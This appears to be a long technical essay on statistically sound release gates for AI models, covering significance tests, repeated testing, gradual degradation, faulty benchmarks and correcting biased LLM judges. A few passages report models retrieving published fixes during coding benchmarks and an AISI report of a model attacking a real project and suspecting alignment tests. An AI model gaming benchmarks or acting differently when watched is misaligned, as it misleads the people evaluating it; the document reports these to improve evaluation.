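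The other rule of thumb treats a version as degraded if at least 5% of its marks change. The small model with 8-bit weights and calculations fails that rule because 8.7% of its marks changed, even though it gained slightly more correct answers than it lost. The large model with an 8-bit cache lost more than it gained, but it passes because only 4.2% of its marks changed. The balance between losses and gains shows whether a model is worse, while the number of changed marks mostly reflects how many questions are borderline.

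The evidence for the 0.79-point loss is very strong. The evidence for the 0.29-point loss is weaker than its p-value of 2.5% suggests. The researchers tested each of 13 versions in three ways, so a few p-values below 5% would be likely even if no version were worse. The 0.29-point loss is still plausible because the same technique clearly damaged the smaller model.

A change that is certain to do harm tests the method better. Kübler and colleagues cut the limit for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from its normal 128,000 tokens per question to 32,000, so it could run out of room on hard problems. Its score fell from 65.6% to 58.6%, and the method flagged the change. A plain rerun, which scored 66.1%, passed.

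That experiment ran every question 24 times, so the researchers average each version's results on each question. Treating the runs as separate questions would make almost any difference look significant, because repeats add no new questions. For each question, the researchers then randomly decide whether to swap the two versions' averages, and they recalculate the overall difference. They repeat this 100,000 times, and the p-value is roughly the share of rounds that produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

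Whether a gate can detect such small losses depends mainly on the number of questions. Suppose the team in the running example compares two versions on its 400 questions and the marks differ on 40. The McNemar test flags the new version only if it loses at least 26 of the 40, which is a net drop of 3 points. If the new version is truly 2 points worse, the test flags it about a third of the time.

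A team can save effort by leaving out questions whose marks never change. Kübler and colleagues ran the small model ten times, with some randomness, on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and 5,604 got the same mark every time. Dropping those would shorten the test by almost half and keep 89% of the changes caused by the 8-bit cache. But the shorter test would miss a new version that fails questions the old one always got right, and those failures are the clearest sign of real damage. The same loss would also lower the score by more points on the shorter test, so the owner would have to reset the tolerance.

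### A harmful candidate in 32 categories

A gate that blocks a version only when the McNemar test flags it follows the no-detected-harm rule with a tolerance of zero. Zhang and colleagues measured how often gates using the no-detected-harm rule release a harmful candidate. They simulated the scores so that they knew the candidate's true performance. The candidate was 2.2 points worse than the incumbent in one category and 8 points better in all the others. The tolerance was 2 points in every category, so a gate should block this candidate. Each category had 512 questions, and the table shows how often each rule released the candidate in 20,000 trials.

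| Rule | 1 category | 8 categories | 32 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-detected-harm gate gets worse with more categories because it then requires stronger evidence of harm in each one. With 32 categories, it blocks a change only if at least one category has a p-value below 0.16%. A category only slightly past the tolerance almost never produces a p-value that low.

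Zhang and colleagues chose a candidate that only just deserved to be blocked, and few owners would care about the extra 0.2 points. Larger losses are easier to detect, but by a normal approximation, a candidate that is 5 points worse in one category would still pass the 32-category gate about a third of the time.

By contrast, the non-inferiority test blocks many good candidates when there are too few questions. Zhang and colleagues also simulated a candidate that was 1 point better than the incumbent in every category. The table shows how often this candidate passed.

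| Questions per category | 1 category | 8 categories | 32 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 512 | 96% | 69% | 24% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A team that checks 32 categories therefore needs tens of thousands of questions before this gate becomes useful. The 24% in the table is for categories whose chance variation is independent. When the simulated categories shared all their chance variation, the same candidate passed 96% of the time, and the harmful one still passed less than 3% of the time. Real categories will usually fall between these two cases. For instance, if the 32 categories were translations of the same questions into 32 languages, an unusually hard set of questions would affect all of them.

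### A gate that no upgrade could pass

Zhang and colleagues also tried their non-inferiority gate on real models, which were small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In one experiment, they trained an existing network further on all ten digits, which raised its average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. They then blended the old and new networks in different proportions, picked the most promising blend using separate data, and tested it with the gate. They repeated this with five random splits of the data. The gate rejected all five blends, although they were usually more accurate than the old network.

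The gate required the blend to be no more than 3 points worse than the old network on any digit, and it had about 36 test images of each. Zhang and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, the same cautious formula that Renggli and colleagues used to plan sample sizes. For 95% confidence, the margin of error on each digit is

√(2 × ln(20) / 36) = 0.41, or 41 points.

A candidate would have had to beat the old network by about 38 points on every digit to pass. The old network was already right about 95% of the time, so even a perfect candidate would have failed. Reducing the margin to below 3 points would have required about 6,658 images of each digit, but the whole dataset has 1,797 images.

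The formula is unusually cautious, but 36 images would be too few for any method. A candidate that makes new mistakes on 8% of the images of one digit would still make none on a sample of 36 about 5% of the time, since 0.92³⁶ is about 0.05. So even a result with no new mistakes can't rule out a loss of up to 8 points. Ruling out a loss of 3 points takes about 100 images with no new mistakes, or more images if the candidate makes any.

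The gate would have rejected any candidate, so its verdict doesn't measure the quality of these ones. A team can check for this problem before training a new model by calculating whether a perfect score would pass.

### A limit on newly wrong answers

Some gates limit how many previously correct answers a change may break. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) tested such a gate in a simulation of a lender's compliance checks. The simulated system flags customers for review under a set of rules. Partway through, the regulator reinterprets the rules, and the system starts to flag too many people. A search program then proposes changes to the system, and the gate decides which to admit. The simulation contains no language models. A simple program applies the rules, and random noise reverses 2% of its decisions.

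The gate tests each proposal on stored cases and admits it only if it clearly reduces the kind of error that prompted it and breaks no more than 0.5% of the cases that the current system gets right. In 90 simulated runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposals. None of the 144 increased errors on a second set of stored cases that the gate had not used.

For comparison, Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a simpler check that admitted any change with fewer visible errors in recent cases. This check admitted 550 changes, 309 of them harmful. In the simulation, staff review every flagged customer but only 5% of those the system clears, so a change that flags fewer people appears to make fewer mistakes. In 49 of the 90 runs, the system ended up missing more than 10% of the customers it should have flagged.

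The result of zero out of 144 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Akhtyamov made the two sets of stored cases by taking alternate cases from a single stream. A change that passes on one set will nearly always pass on the other. The comparison with the simpler check is better evidence that the gate is useful.

The gate also blocked some changes it should have admitted. In the hardest version of the task, the new interpretation affected many cases at once, and the system could adapt only by replacing a whole rule. The gate admitted the correct replacement in five of ten runs and kept rejecting it in the other five. Across all ten runs, it rejected the correct replacement 24 times.

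The rejections came from noise, which occasionally reverses a rule's answer. When the old rule is wrong and the new rule is right, the same noise can make the old answer right and the new one wrong, and the gate then counts a broken case. The error rates that Akhtyamov reports imply that the correct replacement changes the rule's answer in about 21% of cases. Noise alone should then break about 0.54% of the cases that the old system got right, just above the limit of 0.5%, so whether the change passed depended largely on chance. When Akhtyamov raised the limit to 1.0%, the gate admitted the correct change in all ten runs and still admitted no harmful changes.

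A limit of 1.0% would be too low for a real language model. The simulation applies the same noise to the old and new versions of a case, whereas a real model's answers vary separately on each run. In the running example, the unchanged assistant has 64 questions that it gets right half the time. On a rerun, about 16 of its 360 correct answers will turn wrong, which is 4.4%, so either limit would block it. Akhtyamov suggests setting the limit according to the noise expected in the cases that a change affects. Another option is to compare lost answers with gained ones, as the McNemar test does, because noise produces both in roughly equal numbers.

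In the same simulation, when the stored cases kept their labels from before the reinterpretation, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the correct one 470 times, because behaviour that was right under the new rules still counted as an error. Someone has to update the expected answers before the gate can accept a correct change.

### Repeated attempts

A gate's error rates are usually calculated for one attempt per candidate. As the discussion of retesting showed, an assistant with a true score of 89% passes a plain 90% threshold 16% of the time in one run, 40% if the team accepts any pass in three runs, and 82% if it accepts any pass in ten. A guard band lowers the pass rates, but they still rise with repeated attempts. An assistant with a true score of exactly 90% passes the strict limit of 91.6% about 5% of the time with one attempt and 14% with three.

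A team that wants to allow three attempts can divide the 5% by three. For run noise alone, this raises the strict limit on each attempt from 91.6 to 92.1 and keeps the chance that an assistant at the threshold passes any of the three below 5%.

Trying many candidates has the same effect. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search in which every candidate was slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. Each had less than a 4% chance of passing a non-inferiority test. When a team tested 100 of them and released any that passed, it released at least one in 97.5% of trials. When the team divided the test's 5% error rate by 100, the figure fell to 3.0%.

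The 97.5% is close to a worst case because these candidates had independent errors. Versions of one model tend to be lucky or unlucky on the same questions, so searching among them adds fewer independent chances of a lucky score. Still, the team often won't know how similar its candidates are, and the correction works either way.

The correction makes the gate much harder to pass. In the running example, counting only run noise, a team that tests 100 candidates would need a limit of 93.3, and an assistant whose true score is 93.3 would pass only half the time. It usually takes less work to choose one candidate in advance on separate development questions, which keeps the limit at 91.6.

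Choosing in advance doesn't help when new versions keep arriving over months and the team has only one test set. This is common in medicine, where patient data are hard to collect. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) looked for a less strict correction for this case. The developer learns only whether each version passed, but may use that result when designing the next one. With four versions there are 15 possible tests: one for the first version, two for the second (depending on the first result), four for the third and eight for the fourth. The standard correction divides the 5% among all 15, leaving 0.33% for each.

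The improved method reuses the error allowance from successful tests. If the first version passes, its 0.33% moves to the next test, which the developer can run at 0.67%. If that version also passes, the third can be tested at 1.0%. A developer who is confident in every version can put the whole 5% on the first test and carry it forward after each success, but a single failure then ends the sequence. The method can also account for similarity between successive versions. In the paper's experiments, it controlled the rate of bad approvals and approved substantially more good versions than the standard correction did.

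### Small losses over many releases

A tolerance that is reasonable for one release can allow a large loss over many. Suppose a team releases a new version every month and accepts a drop of up to 1 point from the version in use. After a year, the assistant in the running example could have fallen from 90% to 78% without any release breaking the rule.

How fast small losses add up depends on the gate. Suppose twelve candidates in a row over a year are each exactly 1 point worse than the version in use. A no-detected-harm gate releases each of them with 95% probability, so the expected loss over the year is 11.4 points. The expected loss is 6 points under the point-estimate rule and 0.6 points with a non-inferiority test.

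The non-inferiority test gives weaker protection against smaller losses, especially when the measurement is precise. With a standard error of 0.1 points, a candidate that is 0.7 points worse passes 91% of the time. Twelve such candidates would together lose more than 7 points on average. Collecting more data wouldn't prevent these losses, because the owner agreed to accept each of them and the test is working correctly.

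Medical researchers call this problem bio-creep. It can arise when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same process in diagnostic software. The simulation tracked sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. The gate required statistical evidence that an update improved at least one of these and lowered neither by more than 5 points.

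In one simulation, each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, alternating which one it lowered. Two updates in a row therefore left both measures 1.25 points lower, although each update looked like a fair trade on its own. A gate that compared each update with the version in use approved about nine of them. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%, and specificity fell by nearly as much.

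Comparing every update with the original version prevented most of that decline, but it failed in a second simulation, where the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. Once the software was much better than the original, almost any version could beat the original, so the gate approved about 42 updates, including many that made the software worse. The table shows the average sensitivity at the end of each simulation.

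| What the gate compares each update with | Steady decline | Rises and falls |
|---|---|---|
| Version in use | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Only the gate that compared each update with every approved version did well in both simulations. It also limits bad approvals within a moving window to an allowance the owner sets, here an average of 0.2 in 15 time steps. Each test uses up part of the allowance, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. If tests never dropped out, the allowance would run out and the gate would stop approving anything.

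This protection slows down good updates a little. In a third simulation, every proposed version was 4 points better on both measures than the one in use. The software's sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the period with the stricter gate and 77.1% with the gate that compared new versions only with the one in use. Sensitivity reached about 80% by the end with both gates.

The simulated developers in the first two cases followed patterns that Feng and colleagues designed to produce bad approvals, so the results don't show how often bio-creep happens in practice. The simulations in the table also assume the patients stay the same. When the researchers let the ranking of the versions change over time, the stricter gate approved versions that were only temporarily better, and the software ended up worse than if nobody had updated it.

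### Fixed references and loss budgets

Zhang and colleagues mention two ways to limit the total loss over a series of releases but test neither. A team can compare every release with one fixed reference version, or it can set a budget for the total loss and deduct each release's tolerance from it.

The difference matters once the product has improved, because the budget limits the loss from any earlier version, while the fixed reference limits only the loss from the first. Suppose the assistant starts the year at 90% and reaches 94% by June, and the owner is willing to lose 2 points. With the January version as a fixed reference, later releases may fall to 88%, losing all of the improvement and more. With a budget of 2 points for the year, the assistant can't drop below 92% after reaching 94%, provided each release stays within its tolerance.

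Keeping to the budget requires much more precise measurements. A budget of 2 points spread evenly over twelve releases allows one sixth of a point per release. For a gate to approve an equally good candidate 95% of the time at that tolerance, the comparison would need a standard error of about 0.05 points. The best comparison in the running example, with five runs of each version on the same questions, has a standard error of 0.9 points.

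An owner could instead save the budget for deliberate sacrifices, such as switching to a cheaper model that scores 1 point lower, and give every other release a tolerance of zero. Those releases would have to show a clear improvement, so there would be fewer of them. That may suit a team that now ships small changes without knowing whether they help.

A fixed reference is easier to measure against because each comparison can use the whole 2 points. However, the team has to keep the old version running, because saved scores from January aren't a safe substitute if the questions or the judge have changed. The comparison also becomes noisier as the versions grow apart, since they disagree on more questions and testing them on the same set cancels less of the error.

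A gate can also combine the two methods by requiring each candidate to pass a non-inferiority test against both the version in use and the best earlier release. As with the 32 categories, the team doesn't need to correct for the number of tests, because a candidate has to pass both, but it does need to correct for the number of releases. Dividing the 5% by twelve keeps the chance of a bad release during the year below 5%, but makes every release harder to approve.

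Feng and colleagues found no automatic policy that could limit errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest letting an automatic gate handle frequent small updates and having experts do a full review every couple of years.

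## Experiments that expose systematic error

Suppose the judge in the running example is lenient and adds 2 points to the assistant's score in every run. Write b for this bias, σ for the run-to-run standard deviation and n for the number of runs that the team averages. The average is then wrong by b plus the mean of n random errors. Since the random part is as likely to be positive as negative, it doesn't add to or subtract from b in the long run, and the mean squared error is

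b² + σ²/n.

With b = 2 and σ = 1, the mean squared error is 5 for one run and 4.04 for twenty-five. The typical error is the square root of this, so 24 extra runs reduce it only from 2.2 points to 2.0.

The extra runs can also do harm. Suppose the assistant's true score is 89, so the judge gives it 91 on average, and the gate uses the strict rule, which requires 90 plus 1.645 standard errors. The table counts only run noise.

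| Runs averaged | Passing score | False release with a fair judge | False release with the lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6 | 0.4% | 26% |
| 4 | 90.8 | less than 0.1% | 64% |
| 25 | 90.3 | less than 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The guard band allows only for random error, so it narrows as the team adds runs. By the third run the passing score has dropped below 91, and each run after that makes the wrong verdict more certain.

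A constant shift does not change the spread of past scores, so the team cannot detect it from those scores alone. To find the error, the team has to change something that all its past runs had in common or compare its scores with an independent measurement.

### Six resource settings for one model

Anthropic began the infrastructure noise study described earlier after its own Terminal-Bench scores did not match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of its tasks were failing because the computing environment broke down. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system killed any task that exceeded the recommended amount, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns.

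Three of the six resource limits that Anthropic then compared show the pattern:

| Resource limit | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| As the benchmark specifies | 5.8% | (baseline) |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to three times the specification, the extra resources prevented crashes but had no clear effect on the score, because most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so the model was solving tasks it couldn't solve before. In one task, fitting a statistical network, some models first install a large collection of data-science tools and run out of memory before they write any code. Others program the mathematics from scratch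 and stay within the limit.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems with up to five times the usual memory, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by 1.54 points. A shift of that size would still lift an assistant with a true score of 89 over a threshold of 90.

A team that always tests under the strictest limit would never learn from its past runs that the same model scores 6 points higher with no limit. Which score is the right one depends on how the model will be used. A model that will run on small machines should be tested under a tight limit, so the owner has to decide which setting represents real use.

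Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the system kills the task. The two should be close enough that scores at either end fall within noise of each other. For Terminal-Bench, it suggests a limit of three times the specification, where scores did not differ significantly from those at the strictest setting (p = 0.40).

That test has the same weakness as the no-detected-harm rule. If the difference was about 2 points, a two-sided p-value of 0.40 implies a standard error of roughly 2.4, so the true difference could plausibly be nearly 7 points. Under that test, a smaller experiment would have justified a wider range of resources, because it would have detected less. It would be safer to decide first how large a shift is acceptable, then widen the range only while the whole confidence interval for the difference stays within that amount.

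Settings other than memory can also shift a score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. For open models, which many companies host, it found that the choice of host mattered most. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch AI counted as failures in its comparison. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the cap on an agent's computation changes its measured capability.

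### Broken questions and published answers

Benchmark tasks can be faulty. SWE-Bench Pro is a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks drawn from the history of real software projects. An agent has to write a requested feature, and hidden tests check whether the code is correct. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of the benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

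The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. OpenAI also stood to gain from retiring the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI's coding agent had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in an index from the analytics firm Artificial Analysis. The firm had already replaced the benchmark in June because some models were copying published solutions. The replacement raised OpenAI's agent from 65 to 76 on the index, past an Anthropic agent at 73.

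The faults can lower or raise scores. In one task the instructions called for a single space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed. Other tasks have tests so weak that incomplete work passes. The engineers identified weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent-led review did so in 4.1%. The best models had reached 80.3% by the time of the audit. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. A team therefore can't correct a score by adding back a fixed number of points for broken tasks.

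Reruns don't reveal most of these faults either, because a test that no correct solution can satisfy fails every time. In the running example, if the answer key were wrong on 20 of the 400 questions, an assistant that would otherwise score 90% on every part of the test would average about 85.5%.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro five months earlier as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults, so at least about 16% of the full benchmark is faulty. The published answers had also leaked into training data. All the models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible from the description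 alone.

Answers can also leak during the test. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain of the software company Cursor, reports that when Cursor closed off access to the published fixes for SWE-Bench Pro, the score of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor sells a coding product that competes with those of the model developers and promotes its own private benchmark, so it benefits when public benchmarks look unreliable. But the score of its own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which makes the result harder to dismiss as marketing.

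The lower figures may slightly understate ability, because Cursor blocked nearly all internet access and programmers can normally read documentation. Discounting every task where a model looked up the answer would also understate ability. An AI auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks. With access blocked, its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve around three quarters of those tasks unaided.

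A model may also act differently because it recognises a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) is AISI's October 2026 report on an incident in July, when a model under test attacked a real software project. It reports that newer Anthropic models misbehaved less in simulations but also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is real.

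### When comparison with the incumbent cancels the bias

Many teams hope to avoid these problems by testing the candidate and the incumbent side by side. If the two versions have biases b₁ (candidate) and b₂ (incumbent), then on average

measured difference = true difference + (b₁ − b₂).

The bias cancels when it affects both versions equally. If the accepted answer to a question is wrong and both versions answer correctly, each loses one mark and the difference between their scores stays the same. For this to work, the team has to run both versions with the same questions, judge and settings.

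Cursor's results show that cancellation can fail badly even with identical settings. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages.

| Model | Published fixes accessible | Access closed off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% |

Suppose Opus 4.6 is the incumbent. Opus 4.8 leads it by 14.8 points in the open test, where models can reach the answers, but by only 6.0 in the closed test, where they can't. Composer 2.5 leads Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points in the open test but trails it by 4.5 in the closed one, so a gate that compared the two under identical open conditions would have approved a worse model. The open test favored the newer models because they used the available answers, which Opus 4.6 mostly did not do.

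Resource limits can have a similar effect. A tight limit hurts a candidate that uses resource-heavy tools more than an incumbent that uses lighter ones, so the comparison partly measures how well each version suits the test machine. Epoch AI's figures of up to 11 and up to 15 points suggest that a scaffold can favour one model over another by more than most gates would tolerate. Epoch still considers one standard scaffold usually enough for comparing models, which is reasonable for large gaps.

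With a judge, some bias remains even when it treats both versions alike. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two rates. Let a be the share of right answers that it accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the true score is θ, the judge's average score is

aθ + f(1 − θ).

The lenient judge in the running example might accept every right answer and 2 in every 11 wrong ones. At a true score of 89, 11 answers in 100 are wrong and the judge accepts 2 of them, so the measured score is 91. The same judge would add 3.6 points at a true score of 80 and 0.9 points at 95.

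Because the judge's errors favor weaker versions, it multiplies every true difference by a − f, which here is 9/11, or 0.82. A candidate that is truly 2 points worse than the incumbent looks 1.6 points worse. The bias cancels only if the two versions are equally good. Lee and colleagues also consider a poorer judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its factor is 0.6, so a 2-point loss would look like 1.2 points. An owner who wants to allow a real loss of 1 point would need to set the tolerance on that judge's scores at 0.6 points.

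This arithmetic assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for both versions. Suppose a candidate with a true score of 89 writes more persuasively than the incumbent, so the judge accepts 3 in 11 of the candidate's wrong answers but only 2 in 11 of the incumbent's. That difference alone adds one point to the candidate's measured score.

### Varying the setup on purpose

Instead of repeating one setup, a team can spread its runs over several. Suppose that different but equally reasonable settings shift the score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, on top of the 1.0 point of run noise. Twenty-five runs in one setting leave a standard error of

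√(1.5² + 1.0²/25) = 1.5 points,

because the average still contains the whole effect of that setting. One run in each of five settings gives

√(1.5²/5 + 1.0²/5) = 0.8 points.

The average of five varied runs is therefore more accurate than that of twenty-five identical ones, provided the settings are a fair sample of those the product will meet. If all five runs have too little memory, the average will be too low. The spread across settings also gives the team a tolerance band that includes the error from the choice of settings.

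Identifying which setting matters takes more runs. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures for one model on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences weren't statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same. In the running example, detecting a 1-point difference between two settings takes about 16 runs of each, by the earlier formula for comparing two versions.

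Varying the settings can't expose a fault they all share. For example, ten different scaffolds will all fail a task whose hidden test is wrong. Combining several evaluations that use the same judge won't expose the judge's errors either, because those errors are correlated across the evaluations.

### Testing systems of known quality

A laboratory checks its instruments on samples with known values, as in the livestock example from the OIML guide. A release team can do the same by having people carefully mark one system's answers and then running the automated evaluation on that system. If the system's true score on those questions is 89 and it averages 91 over 25 automated runs, the bias is about 2 points, with an error of 0.2 from run noise.

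One such system isn't enough to correct the scores of others, because the lenient judge's bias depends on quality, but two would do better. Systems with true scores of 80 and 95 would average 83.6 and 95.9 with this judge. The line through those two points recovers the factor of 0.82 and lets the team convert any score in between.

Testing a known system is a good way to find faults in the setup. If its score suddenly drops 6 points, something in the evaluation has probably broken. But this method is bad at catching errors that depend on what the candidate does. A team that had used Opus 4.6 as its known system would have measured a bias of 0.3 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and then missed a bias of 9.1 points in Opus 4.8's score. Checking tests against known solutions can also miss errors. The original developers' code passes an overly strict test because they wrote the test for that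 code, while other correct solutions fail.

### Checking the judge against people

When the doubt is about the marking, people can mark a sample of the same answers that the judge has marked. Lee and colleagues use the sample to estimate a and f, then reverse the formula:

corrected score = (judge's score − f) / (a − f).

With the lenient judge, a score of 91 becomes (0.91 − 0.182)/0.818 = 0.89, the correct value. The sample can have a different proportion of wrong answers from the test, as long as the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both. It should include the candidate's own answers, since the judge may accept wrong answers from the candidate more often than it did from its predecessors.

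*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares several methods for estimating how often one model beats another. It reports that when the judge's bias was large, uncorrected 90% confidence intervals contained the right value 0% of the time, while corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should.

For a gate, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, leave the judge's score alone and move the threshold. A true score of 90 corresponds to a score of 91.8 from the lenient judge, so the team starts there. It then adds a margin of 1.645 standard errors, where the squared standard error has three parts:

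T′(1 − T′)/n + (1 − T)² f(1 − f)/w + T² a(1 − a)/r.

T is the original threshold, T′ the converted one, and n the number of answers that only the judge marks. The human-marked sample contains w wrong answers and r right ones. The first part covers chance variation in the judge-marked test, and the other two cover uncertainty about the judge.

Suppose people mark 200 answers and find 22 wrong, and the judge had accepted 4 of those 22 and all 178 right ones. With 400 judge-marked answers, the standard error is 1.6 points and the passing score rises to 94.4. An assistant would need a true score of about 93.2 to pass half the time. Using only the 200 human marks, it would need 93.5, so the judge helps very little here. It helps more when it marks more answers. With 10,000 fresh questions for the judge to mark, the necessary true score falls to 91.7, and after that only more human marking can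 lower it noticeably.

A poor judge can make the score less precise than human marking alone. With the judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a sample of 200 would leave a standard error of 3.8 points in the corrected score near the threshold, however many answers the judge marks. Human marking of the same 200 answers, without the judge, gives a standard error of 2.1 points. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge is worth using, which this judge does not meet.

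Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects for a judge's bias by taking its average over all the answers and adjusting it by the average difference between human and judge marks in a human-marked sample. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies this method to search rankings. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, it usually blocked fewer good systems than their own method, especially with poor judges. However, it doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes, and Lee and colleagues show that it can become biased when the human-marked sample differs from the test.

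All these corrections assume the human marks are correct. That assumption is safer for delivery dates than for tone or harmfulness, where careful people disagree.

### An allowance that averaging does not shrink

If a team can't correct a bias, it can set a limit B on how large the bias might be and add that to the guard band:

passing score = T + B + 1.645 × σ/√n.

With B = 2, the passing score is 93.6 for one run and 92.3 for twenty-five. The assistant with a true score of 89, scored by the lenient judge, now passes 0.4% of the time after one run and almost never after twenty-five. Extra runs help again because they narrow only the part of the margin that comes from random error. Combining B with σ before dividing by √n would be a mistake, because the allowance for bias would then shrink as runs were added.

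Anthropic's advice on leaderboards is an informal allowance for systematic error. The company suggests treating leads of less than 3 points on agentic coding benchmarks with scepticism until the resource settings are documented and matched, and notes that the effect of infrastructure comes on top of the usual statistical uncertainty.

With this allowance, an assistant with a true score of 92 passes only 5% of the time if the judge turns out to be fair, and more runs won't change that. B should therefore be measured wherever possible, but a small sample leaves it very uncertain. When a judge has accepted 4 of 22 wrong answers, the 95% interval for its real rate runs from about 5% to 40%, so near the threshold it could be adding anywhere from half a point to 4 points to the score. A cautious owner would have to set B at 4, making the passing score 94.3 after twenty-five runs. If people had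 checked 220 wrong answers and the judge had accepted 40, the upper limit would fall to about 24%, which would lower B to 2.4 and the passing score to 92.7. At the running example's error rate, finding 220 wrong answers means marking about 2,000 answers by hand, unless the team looks for wrong ones deliberately.

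## Records of scores and gates over time

A noise band calculated from the scores of past releases treats real changes between versions as noise. Suppose a support assistant's score rose by exactly one point with each version, from 71% to 90% over twenty releases, on a test with no noise. The sample standard deviation of those scores is 5.9 points, so a band of 1.96 standard deviations around their mean of 80.5% runs from about 69% to 92%. If the next version fell from 90% to 70%, the team would attribute the drop to ordinary variation.

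The standard deviation measures distance from a common mean, so it counts steady improvement as spread. If each of n versions gains d points on the one before, the gains alone contribute d² × n(n + 1)/12 to the variance. With d = 1 and n = 20, that is 35, equivalent to a standard deviation of 5.9 points. This contribution grows with n, so a longer record makes the standard deviation a worse estimate of noise.

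### Noise from successive differences

Manufacturers have the same problem when a tool slowly wears down. On a control chart, the graph they use to monitor output, they often estimate the noise from the differences between neighbouring measurements:

estimated σ = (mean absolute difference between successive scores) / 1.128.

The divisor is 2/√π, or about 1.128, which is the average gap between two independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In the example every difference is 1 point, so the estimate is 1/1.128, or 0.89. The test has no noise, so the correct value is 0, but 0.89 is much closer to it than 5.9. The table compares the two estimates for several records of twenty scores.

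| Record | True run noise | Ordinary standard deviation | Successive differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1 point per version | 0 | 5.9 | 0.89 |
| Gain of 1 point per version | 1.0 | about 6.0 | about 1.24 |
| Gain of 0.25 points per version | 1.0 | about 1.8 | about 1.02 |
| One jump of 4 points halfway | 0 | 2.1 | 0.19 |

When there is no trend, the method needs about twenty scores to match the precision that the ordinary formula gets from twelve. Its estimate is also too low when neighbouring runs share conditions, such as a server that stays busy for days. If the errors of neighbouring runs have a correlation of r, the estimate is about σ√(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The halved estimate is right for comparing two neighbouring runs, but much too small for comparing a score with a fixed threshold of 90.

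Neither formula can separate noise from real ups and downs between versions, so the team needs reruns to do that. If it runs every release three times and pools the spread within each release, changes between releases don't affect the estimate. Twenty releases then give 40 degrees of freedom, two from each, and the true σ lies between 0.82 and 1.28 times the estimate with 95% confidence, provided the noise stayed the same throughout.

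### A long history or a recent window

A team that uses only its last five scores avoids most of the trend but gets a rough estimate of σ. It can instead set the centre of the band from recent runs of the version in use, and the width from the longer record of how much scores vary within each release.

The width of a tolerance band can also become outdated when the noise changes. *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020) shows a speed test at the database company MongoDB whose noise changed partway through its history. On a question-and-answer test, the width also needs updating as the average score approaches 100%.

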